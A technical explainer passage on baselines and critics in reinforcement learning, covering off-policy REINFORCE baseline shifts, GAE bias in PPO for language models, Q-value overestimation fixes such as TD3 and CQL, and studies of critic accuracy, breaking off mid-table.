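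When the baseline is below the average reward, the weights on the data add up to a positive number, and imitation limits how far the policy can move. The policy changes abruptly once the baseline reaches the average, because the weights then add up to zero. The objective becomes linear in the policy's parameters and has no maximum, so training pushes the parameters apart without end.

Arnal and colleagues saw the same change in a bandit with 100 arms, where the data policy's average reward was about 0.54. Raising the baseline towards 0.54 improved the result of a single round of training. But at 0.54 the policy collapsed to one arm and did not recover over 40 rounds of fresh data. After those 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 had produced worse results than baselines of 0.5 or less. A very low baseline avoids the collapse but slows training.

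They then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and replaced the data-generating policy only once every 250 updates. The baseline was the average reward of eight answers plus a shift. With no shift, all seven runs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed, and positive shifts caused earlier collapse. A shift of −0.1 kept training stable. Rewards were 1 or −1, so this shift is equivalent to −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

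Their method also did better than GRPO in this setting, though they called for more tests. In a later comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% across seven maths benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. But GRPO scored higher on the AMC contest and on both years of the harder AIME contest (18.5% to 14.2% on AIME 2025).

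A low baseline reinforces the responses in the data, so its effect depends on where the data come from. If the policy generates its own data, a low baseline reinforces its latest habits, and chance patterns in the samples can grow. This is why low baselines caused trouble in the on-policy results. Older data don't change as the policy changes, so imitating them holds the policy in place, which is why the advice there is to lower the baseline. Real systems fall between these two cases, and Arnal and colleagues conclude that the baseline needs to be lower the longer training continues on data from the same policy.

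### Fading out old failures

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) reached the same result about imitation but objected to relying on it. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1. An on-policy learner stops sampling a wrong answer once that answer becomes unlikely. In a fixed dataset, the wrong answer keeps appearing, and each update on it lowers its log probability further, with no lower limit. This can eventually ruin the model. A lower baseline prevents the damage by giving failures less weight, but the model then learns less from them.

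The alternative from Le Roux and colleagues gives right answers their full weight and multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by π/μ, capped at 1, so that weight shrinks as the current policy becomes less likely to give that answer. On a benchmark of school maths problems, plain REINFORCE made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worse as the data aged, and PPO stopped improving, while their method continued to improve. The baseline still mattered because it set the balance between positive and negative examples, and they found that the average reward alone was not enough to choose it well.

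### Which baseline leaves the best policy alone?

At a minimum, a training method's average update should leave an optimal policy unchanged. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) asked when this holds for data from another policy, considering updates that weight whole responses and use a baseline that depends only on the prompt. These updates can meet the requirement in two ways. One is importance weighting over the whole response, which has the noise problem described above. The other combines a penalty for moving away from a reference policy with one particular baseline.

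With a penalty of strength β, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy. At the optimum, this penalised reward is the same for every response the reference policy can give. If it were higher for one response, giving that response more often would raise the average. Subtracting this shared value as the baseline gives every response a weight of zero, so the policy stays where it is, whichever policy produced the data.

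Suppose the reference policy solves the maths problem 30% of the time and β is 1, a much stronger penalty than usual. The optimal policy then solves it 53.8% of the time. A right response has a penalised reward of 1 − log(0.538/0.3), and a wrong one has 0 − log(0.462/0.7). Both equal 0.416, which is the baseline that leaves this policy unchanged. Either policy's success rate, 0.3 or 0.538, would be the wrong baseline. In practice no one needs to know the right baseline in advance, because at the optimum the average penalised reward in any group of responses equals it.

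Without the penalty, no baseline can keep the optimal policy unchanged in general. That policy gives only top-scoring responses, but the data contain others with different rewards, and one number can't reduce all their weights to zero. The result concerns only whether training leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Cao and colleagues also studied a baseline deliberately set lower than this. They interpret the shift as pessimism, a standard principle for learning from fixed data, which assumes that actions are worse than they look where the data are thin. The extra imitation has this effect because it keeps the policy close to responses in the data. With the shift, their performance guarantee requires data that cover only the policy whose performance one wants to match, rather than every policy the method might consider.

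Anyone who wants to apply these results has to check the sign of the shift, since papers write it in different ways:

| Work | Baseline as written | Change that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | Average reward + δV | Negative δV |
| *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* | Average reward − β | Positive β |
| Cao and colleagues | Average penalised reward − δ | Positive δ |
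| Le Roux and colleagues | A constant c | Smaller c |
| Decugis and colleagues | Average reward + δ_A | Negative δ_A |

Decugis and colleagues describe asymmetric REINFORCE with a positive δ_A, which raises the baseline. Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering the baseline instead, and in their experiments with old data, raising it made training collapse.

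## What goes wrong when a critic's predictions replace observed rewards?

Most PPO training bootstraps, replacing part of the observed return with the critic's predictions. The critic's errors then influence which actions the policy learns to prefer, and collecting more samples does not average those errors away.

### The temporal-difference error and GAE

The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the expected value of the state that follows. The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far a critic V departs from this rule on one observed step:

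δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

rₜ is the reward after step t, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1. V is zero once the answer is finished, so the last TD error compares the real grade with the critic's final prediction. The earlier TD errors compare one prediction with another.

GAE adds up the TD errors with shrinking weights:

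Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, every prediction after V(sₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these predictions cancel and leave the observed return minus V(sₜ). At lower values of λ, GAE is a weighted average of estimates that use one observed reward, two observed rewards and so on, with the critic's prediction in place of the remaining rewards.

With n tokens left, the estimate that uses the whole observed return has a weight of λⁿ⁻¹. If λ is 0.99 and 1,000 tokens are left, this weight is about 0.00004. The advantage of an early token in a long answer therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

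### How the critic's error reaches the policy

Write the critic's prediction as the true value plus an error e(s). If the critic were exact, GAE would give the right advantage on average at any λ, so the bias comes entirely from e. Each TD error contains γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ), which means that every later error enters the sum twice. The error k steps ahead enters once with weight γ(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹ and once with weight −(γλ)ᵏ, which leaves γ(1 − λ)(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹. The total error in the expected advantage is

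−e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) · E[e(sₜ₊₁) + γλe(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²e(sₜ₊₃) + … | sₜ, aₜ]

The −e(sₜ) term is an ordinary baseline error, so it cancels on average. The sum of later errors depends on the action, because the action affects which states come next. This sum disappears at λ = 1, where its factor 1 − λ is zero.

With γ = 1, the weights on the later errors add up to 1 − λⁿ⁻¹. This is close to 1 far from the end of an answer, so the weighted sum is roughly an average of the critic's errors over the next 1/(1 − λ) tokens, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. If one way of starting a proof leads to text that the critic overrates by 0.3, that start gets an unearned bonus of almost 0.3 on average.

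*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the bias in PPO's updates in terms of λ and the critic's error. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* warns that, no matter how many samples training uses, bias can prevent it from converging or lead it to a poor policy that is not even a local optimum.

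### Why a uniform error changes the length of answers

A critic that is wrong by the same amount in every unfinished state might seem safe, but a finished answer has no such error. Suppose γ = 1 and the critic is too high by c until the answer ends. With n tokens left, the later errors contribute c(1 − λⁿ⁻¹), and the current state contributes −c. The total is −cλⁿ⁻¹, which depends on how soon the answer ends:

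| Tokens left, including this one | Error if the critic is 0.2 too high | Error if the critic is 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.200 | +0.200 |
| 10 | −0.126 | +0.126 |
| 50 | −0.016 | +0.016 |
| 200 | about 0 | about 0 |

*(λ = 0.95)*

Suppose a model has written a complete solution and can either stop or add 49 tokens of checking before stopping. If checking never changes the grade, both choices have a true advantage of zero. If the critic's predictions are 0.2 too high, stopping gets an average advantage of −0.2 and checking gets −0.016, so training favours checking. If they are 0.2 too low, training favours stopping.

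When an answer ends, the real grade replaces the critic's prediction. If the prediction was too high, ending looks like a loss that continuing would postpone, and if it was too low, ending looks like a gain. At λ = 1, the error is −c whatever the answer's length, so it no longer favors longer or shorter answers.

The preference is strongest near a possible stopping point. At λ = 0.95, the error is almost the same for continuations of 200 and 2,000 tokens, so a uniform bias does not directly favour either length. But if a model could stop at many points in an answer, the same small incentive applies at each of them.

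### Starting the critic from a reward model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance Seed trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length about competition maths. With ordinary PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter, and its scores fell. A program graded only the final answer, so the reward did not obviously favour short reasoning.

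Yuan and colleagues traced the problem to two common practices in RLHF. One was setting λ to 0.95, a value used in simulated robotics and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and returns are noisy. The other was initializing the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both networks take text as input and output a number.

A reward model learns to score an answer at its last token. It tends to score an unfinished answer lower the more of it is missing. When the same network serves as a critic, its predictions rise as the answer grows, even if the chance of success stays the same. Every rise produces a positive TD error, and GAE adds these errors together. Yuan and colleagues found that advantages were more inflated for earlier tokens.

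They concluded that training favoured early tokens and so shortened the answers. The inflated advantages can't fully explain the shorter answers, because an offset shared by every possible next token cancels on average. A more complete explanation is that the critic's predictions were too low for unfinished answers, so stopping replaced a low prediction with the real grade, while continuing led to more low predictions. The last column of the table above shows this pattern, although the real errors varied along the answer.

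### When a critic learns from its own predictions

The low λ also affected how the critic learned. The usual training target for a critic is the GAE advantage plus the critic's old prediction for the same state. If γ = 1 and the only reward is a final grade R, this target equals

(1 − λ) · [V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻²V(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁)] + λⁿ⁻¹R

The critic's target is a weighted average of the real grade and the critic's own later predictions. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens left, the grade has a weight of about 0.006. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, but the critic predicts 0.9 at every remaining step. The average target is then 0.896, only 0.004 below the critic's prediction, even though that prediction is wrong by 0.6.

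Such a critic can still improve. The grade has a large weight near the end of the answer, so the last predictions improve first and then become better targets for earlier ones. If the critic could fit its targets exactly at every position, each round of fitting would move the correction back by about 20 tokens, so an answer of 10,000 tokens would need roughly 500 rounds. The real number could be very different because a neural network generalises between positions. The true values also change as the policy changes during training.

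*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed more generally why consistent predictions need not be accurate. It studied the Bellman error, the gap between a prediction and the expected reward plus the discounted next prediction. If both predictions are too high by similar amounts, their errors largely cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, predictions that are 1 too high everywhere have a Bellman error of just 0.01. Predictions that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low are equally inaccurate, but their average absolute Bellman error is 1.

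The cancellation makes the Bellman error a poor measure of accuracy. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that at this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average prediction error from about 0.5 to 100. In their experiments, networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error but predicted returns less accurately than networks trained towards targets that stayed fixed during each update, as PPO's do. Learning from predictions can therefore work, but a small training loss is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate.

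Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, found this gap on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. The critic fitted its GAE-based targets closely, but its predictions were about 50% off the true values. It was still useful as a baseline, because agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. In language-model training, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, saw explained variance approach 1 against targets built with λ = 0.99, but training remained unstable.

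### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before training the policy, they trained the critic on answers from a frozen policy, using the real grades as targets. This removed most of the initial bias, and the answers no longer collapsed in length.

They also used separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. The critic's targets used λ = 1, so the critic learned each prediction directly from the final grade. For the policy's advantages, they kept λ below 1 to limit noise. They reasoned that a critic can average out noisy grades as it fits them, whereas noise in the advantages slows the policy's learning.

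With answers limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens, the methods solved these shares of problems from AIME, an American maths competition:

| Method | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, but the two were nearly equal on science questions and programming contests. The amount of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, models scored 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the longest pretraining led to overfitting.

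The 29.4% result may not show the harm from training the critic at λ = 0.95. A run with λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy had exactly the same AIME and science scores, so the 29.4% result may come from that run. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of bootstrapping in the policy's advantages and does not test the critic's targets.

Other runs do show that keeping a little of the bias from bootstrapping worked better than removing all of it, at least in training runs of this length. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, policy λ values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 gave AIME scores of 34.3%, 41.3% and 41.9%. A policy λ of 1, which removes the bias, gave 29.4%.

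Yuan and colleagues also argued that the policy's update could use any critic without additional bias. Their derivation removes the prediction for the current state, which is harmless, but the critic's later predictions remain in the formula and cause bias whenever λ is below 1. Training the critic on real grades should reduce that bias by making the predictions more accurate, but does not guarantee accuracy. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics trained this way still missed sharp changes in the chance of success within an answer.

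### Matching λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. At λ = 0.95, the final grade has a weight of 0.63 with 10 tokens left and almost zero with 200 left. A follow-up from ByteDance Seed, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), therefore set the policy's λ separately for each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Here l is the length of the answer in tokens, and α controls how much the method relies on the critic. Rearranging gives 1/(1 − λ) = αl, so GAE looks ahead over a fixed fraction of the answer instead of a fixed number of tokens. With the paper's α of 0.05, that fraction is 5%. A 400-token answer gets a λ of 0.95, and a 10,000-token answer gets 0.998. Answers shorter than 400 tokens get a lower λ than before, so they bootstrap more.

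The grade still has almost no direct effect on the beginning of a long answer. Qi and colleagues calculated that its weight at the first token is approximately exp(−1/α), which is about two in a billion for α = 0.05. The formula keeps the reliance on the critic roughly constant across answer lengths, but at this setting that reliance is very high. Early tokens get useful credit only if the critic has learned to predict well from the start of an answer.

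VAPO combined length-adaptive λ, critic pretraining and separate λ values with four other changes to PPO. The full method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. The score fell to 45 without length-adaptive λ, to 33 without separate λ values and to 11 without critic pretraining. Yue, Yuan and colleagues attributed the drop without separate λ values to the decay of the reward signal, so this result supports the case against self-referential targets more clearly than the earlier 29.4% figure.

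The seven changes depend on each other. Removing them one at a time caused drops that add up to 123 points, more than twice the full method's 55-point gain over PPO. The 15 points from length-adaptive λ therefore measure its benefit with the other six changes in place, and it could help ordinary PPO much less.

### How much bootstrapping is worth the bias?

Developers can avoid this bias by setting λ to 1, as *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) did in large-scale PPO training for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO on a maths benchmark, but nearly matched it with λ = 1. This appears to conflict with VC-PPO, where a policy λ of 1 did worse than 0.95. The results may differ because ordinary PPO uses the same λ for the policy and the critic, so raising it also gives the critic better targets. In the VC-PPO comparison, the critic already had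 those targets.

The amount of data per update matters too. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, with batches from 4 to 65,536 attempts. They measured how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means the directions match. Their approximation for a batch of B attempts is

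expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine for the method's average update, and ν measures its noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above c, and bias from bootstrapping lowers c. For example, suppose a bootstrapped method has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, and a method without bootstrapping has c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000. The bootstrapped method's updates are better with 64 attempts, where their cosine is 0.37 against 0.17, but worse with 4,096 attempts, where it is 0.59 against 0.78. The two methods are equal at about 1,160 attempts.

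The training runs broadly followed this pattern. Wei and colleagues used the length-adaptive formula with α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which give the final grade in long answers a weight of at least 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO beat PPO with α = 0.1 in six of seven settings and tied in the other. GRPO beat PPO with the two higher α values only in control tasks of 5 or 25 steps. On maths problems, GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 at 1,024 answers per batch but only tied with PPO with the higher values.

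These critics learned from real final rewards and had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. Even under these favourable conditions, heavy bootstrapping caused enough bias to cancel its advantage in large batches. Wei and colleagues also measured gradients directly on HalfCheetah, using about two million attempts to estimate the true direction. The most heavily bootstrapped updates moved further from that direction as training went on.

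## Why do policies drift towards actions their critic overrates?

The critics in the previous section score states, but many algorithms, especially in robotics and games, train a critic to score individual actions. This critic is called a Q-function, and its score Q(s, a) is the predicted return from taking action a in state s. Training then moves the policy towards the action with the highest score. An error that raises every action's score equally doesn't change which action that is, but errors usually differ between actions. An action can score highest because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and the policy's update doesn't use any observed return to distinguish the two cases.

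### The maximum of noisy estimates

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average. With two actions it is 0.56, and with 100 it is 2.51. The bias nearly disappears when one action is clearly best. If two actions differ in true value by 3, the higher estimate exceeds the better action's true value by less than 0.01 on average.

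The bias does more damage when the critic learns from its own maximum. In Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this kind, the training target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that errors with an average of zero make this target too high on average. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

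The next update starts from the inflated value and takes another maximum. Suppose every state has the ten worthless actions above, all rewards are zero, and the critic makes new errors of the same size at every update. If its predictions are too high by B on average, the targets average γ(B + 1.54), where γ is the discount factor, so B settles at 1.54γ/(1 − γ). The true value is 0, but the predictions average about 14 when γ is 0.9 and 152 when γ is 0.99. Real critics average away part of their noise, so their bias is smaller.

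Thrun and Schwartz also explained why a small bias can ruin a policy. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, an action's value shrinks by a factor of γ for each extra step to the goal. Far from the goal, the values of neighbouring steps are almost equal, so a small overestimate can reverse their order. With five actions and a path of 60 steps, they calculated that learning should fail in the worst case if ε exceeds 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. In their simulated robot task, one type of network often learned values 10 or more above the correct ones, although no reward was larger than 1.

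### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

Random rewards cause the same bias even when the critic is a simple table. In *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010), a Q-learning agent learned to play roulette, choosing between 170 one-dollar bets and walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, the agent valued each bet at more than $22. A slower decay of the learning rate reduced this to a little under $10, which was still high enough that the agent would never walk away.

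More data shrinks the bias only slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a simple task with k equally good actions and a reward noise of σ, the expected overestimate after n episodes is at least on the order of σ√(k log k / n). Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, trains two critics on separate experiences. One critic picks the best action in the next state, and the other supplies that action's value. If the first critic picks an action because it overrates it by chance, the second is not especially likely to overrate it too. Van Hasselt compared the bias to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

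Having one critic pick the action and a second value it can make the estimate too low, since the first sometimes picks an inferior action and the second values that action correctly. This hardly mattered in the roulette task, because almost all the bets were equally bad.

### The smaller of two critics

A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as joint torques, so an algorithm can't list them all and take the maximum. Methods such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) instead train a policy network to output an action, and adjust the network to raise the critic's score for that action. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that these gradual updates also cause overestimation. Compared with an equally small step along the true gradient, a small step along the critic's gradient raises the predicted value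 at least as much and the true value no more. The critic therefore overestimates the new policy's value, unless its predictions were too low to begin with.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured the gap between the critic's predictions and actual returns by training DDPG on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. At intervals during training, it compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the current policy's average discounted return over 1,000 episodes, each starting from a state in the agent's stored experience. The predictions were clearly too high on both robots. Double Q-learning reduced the gap but did not close it, because the two critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's predictions, so their errors were not independent.

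Their algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), therefore uses the smaller of the two predictions:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Both critics train towards the target y, and the policy, which supplies a′, follows the first critic. The effect is easiest to see with a few discrete actions. In this table, each critic has independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the first critic picks the action:

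| Average estimate | Ten actions, all worth 0 | Two actions, worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best action | 0 | 1 |
| First critic's own score | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| Second critic's score (double Q-learning) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Smaller of the two scores (TD3) | −0.05 | 0.42 |

With ten equal actions, taking the minimum of two critics' estimates almost exactly cancels the bias. With two unequal actions, it replaces an overestimate of 0.20 with an underestimate of 0.58. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger accepted underestimation because it spreads less than overestimation. The policy tends to choose overrated actions, so their values enter later targets, while the values of underrated actions mostly don't because the policy avoids them.

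Another experiment in the TD3 paper supports the idea that the policy and critic form a loop. On Hopper, the critic's values converged with a frozen policy even when the targets changed quickly, but diverged with such targets when the policy was also learning from the critic. TD3 therefore updates the policy less often than the critics and changes the targets slowly. It also adds a little noise to the action in the target to reduce the influence of narrow spikes in the critic's scores.

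With those other changes in place, removing the minimum gave these average returns:

| Task | Full TD3 | Without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the minimum helped greatly on Ant but had no meaningful benefit on HalfCheetah, so even in 2018 the benefit depended on the task.

### Why a fixed dataset makes it worse

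An agent that can act will eventually try an action its critic overrates, and the disappointing result will correct the critic, but an agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets that result. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) isolated this difference by training two DDPG agents at the same time on the same data from Hopper. Only one of them acted to collect the data. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. An agent trained on an expert's data also failed, because it soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken and for which the critic had no data.

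One response is to keep the policy near the data. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, did this with a method called BEAR, which restricts the actions that can enter the critic's targets. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the critic instead. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss:

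α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the dataset's actions)

Minimising this penalty pushes down the scores of actions that the policy favours and pushes up the scores of actions in the data. If the critic can fit its loss exactly, the score of action a moves from its ordinary target by

−α · (π(a | s)/μ(a | s) − 1)

where μ is the policy that produced the data. Suppose the data contain one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the current policy picks each half the time, and α is 1. The common action's score rises by 0.44 and the rare one's falls by 4, so the policy's average score falls by 1.78. Single actions can still be overrated, but with a large enough α, the policy's average value is provably no higher than the truth. The proof covers tables, linear critics and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

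Kumar, Zhou and colleagues then compared predicted values with the returns that the policies actually earned on three Hopper datasets. The table gives the prediction minus the true value:

| Dataset | CQL | BEAR | Smaller of two critics | Smallest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | +4 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| Medium and expert | −43 | +66 | +3.7 million | +24,050 |

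Taking a minimum protects against errors that differ between critics, but it helps little when all the critics extrapolate upwards together, as apparently happened here. CQL's advantage in actual performance was smallest on data from a single policy, where it roughly matched the best earlier methods. On Walker2d data that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 91 on the benchmark's normalised scale, compared with 2.7 for the best alternative.

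### When underestimation does the damage

Pessimism suits a fixed dataset because the agent can't check whether an unfamiliar action is good. When the agent can check, pessimism may hurt it by discouraging it from trying such actions. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem pessimistic underexploration. If the minimum of two critics has a false peak, the policy narrows around that peak and stops sampling the actions that would reveal the mistake. An underrated action can stay underrated because the agent doesn't try it often enough to correct the estimate, as it would with an overrated action.

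Ciosek and colleagues solved this by using different estimates for acting and for learning. The critics and the policy still learned from the smaller of two predictions, which equals their mean minus half the gap between them. The method added a multiple of that half-gap to the mean only when choosing which actions to try. It needed fewer samples than the best existing algorithms to learn on the Humanoid robot.

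In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the policy network to as little as 1% of its usual size and left the critics unchanged. Performance fell, in large part because the small policies collected poor data. A full-sized policy also did worse when it learned from a small policy's experience. Replacing the minimum of the two critics' estimates with their mean or maximum often recovered much of the lost performance, and in some tasks the small policy then beat the full-sized one that used the minimum.

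Mastikhina and colleagues attribute the poor data to underestimation, which they measured by comparing the small agents' predictions with those of full-sized agents. But a worse policy earns lower returns, so its correct values are lower too. The gain from removing the minimum is better evidence that pessimism was hurting these agents.

*Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (2024) uses a small test problem to show that slight changes to a task can determine whether overestimation or underestimation is harmful. Overrating an uncertain part of the task helps the agent find the best rewards sooner if they are there, but wastes its time if the rewards there are bad. To be useful, overestimation also has to fade with experience, but in roulette, Q-learning still overrated bets it had tried 100,000 times.

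### Do newer critics still overestimate?

The early experiments used small networks with few safeguards against error. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 combinations of training techniques on 14 simulated control tasks. Layer normalisation, a general method that keeps the signals inside a network at a standard scale, reduced overestimation more than techniques designed to do so. Once an agent had such general safeguards, taking the minimum of two critics' estimates or adding a similar correction often made it perform worse. Taking the minimum helped in locomotion tasks but considerably harmed performance in object-handling tasks.

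Of all the measures tracked, overestimation still correlated most strongly with poor returns, except on the very hard tasks of controlling a simulated dog. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, but the results suggest that it is better to reduce the critic's errors than to subtract a fixed amount from its estimates afterwards. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, using much larger, strongly regularised critics and optimistic exploration. Their method outperformed the leading methods across 40 tasks.

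Larger critics have not solved this problem. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that they can still overfit and become unstable when they train on stored experience. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates also has a drawback, because it always uses the lower estimate when they disagree. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) therefore penalises large disagreements between the critics.

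Some newer critics predict a whole distribution of possible returns. Many do this by classification, dividing the range of returns into bins and predicting a probability for each. This gives a richer training signal, but an algorithm that picks the action with the highest predicted mean still favors actions the critic overrates by chance. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) therefore trains two classification critics and uses the distribution with the lower mean. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), the critic discards the largest values in its target distribution, and performance dropped substantially without this step.

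Classification critics have looked more successful in language-model training. *Start Classifying* (2026) found almost no bias in a critic trained by classification, while one trained on squared error overrated answers that were likely to fail and underrated those likely to succeed. But these critics score states, so their training targets don't involve a maximum over actions.

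## How accurate are the critics used to train language models, and what improves them?

A language-model critic predicts the chance that a partly written answer will turn out correct. Researchers can check this prediction by having the policy complete the partial answer many times and grading the completions. If 77 of 256 completions are correct, the estimated chance is about 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.03. With only 16 completions, the standard error would be about 0.11.

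*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested the accuracy of PPO's critic for a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition maths problems. It counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the success rate of 256 continuations of the same partial answer. Accuracy was low at the start of training and rose to about 65%. The critic often rated hopeless partial answers as promising, and vice versa. Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, possibly because it had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

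Researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic did little better for most of training. Estimates from a few fresh continuations of each step identified the best one far more reliably, so the steps differed measurably in quality.

The VinePPO method replaces the critic with value estimates from sampled continuations, nine per step by default, and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. Each update took up to twice as long as in PPO for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one-third for the smaller. More accurate value estimates could therefore improve training, if a critic could learn to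 make them.

### Do larger critics predict better?

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested whether larger critics are more accurate. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. For each size they tuned the learning rate and the amount of training, then repeated the run with ten random seeds. The test set had 14,190 partial answers to 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations each. The critics' average error barely fell with size, and at every size it varied sharply between seeds.

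An ordinary critic reads the text and outputs a number in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Shan and colleagues attribute its errors to this limit, because predicting whether a solution will succeed can require working through the problem. Earlier theory describes tasks whose value functions are as hard to compute as anything solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute all of these functions in one pass. The theory concerns specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't predict how large the error should be on maths problems.

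Their method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), has the critic write out its reasoning, typically about 300 tokens, before it gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and its recent average reward, because the same half-finished solution is more likely to succeed with a stronger model. The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5 and then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward

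1 − (r − v̂)²

where r is the actual grade and v̂ is the critic's score divided by 10. On average, this reward is highest when v̂ equals the true chance of success. GPT-5 itself was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. Shan and colleagues think GPT-5 didn't know enough about what this particular policy could do.

The reasoning critic had a lower error than the one-pass critic at every size, and its error fell steadily as it grew. It was also better at picking the best of several candidate next passages:

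| Number of candidates | Guessing | One-pass critic | Reasoning critic |
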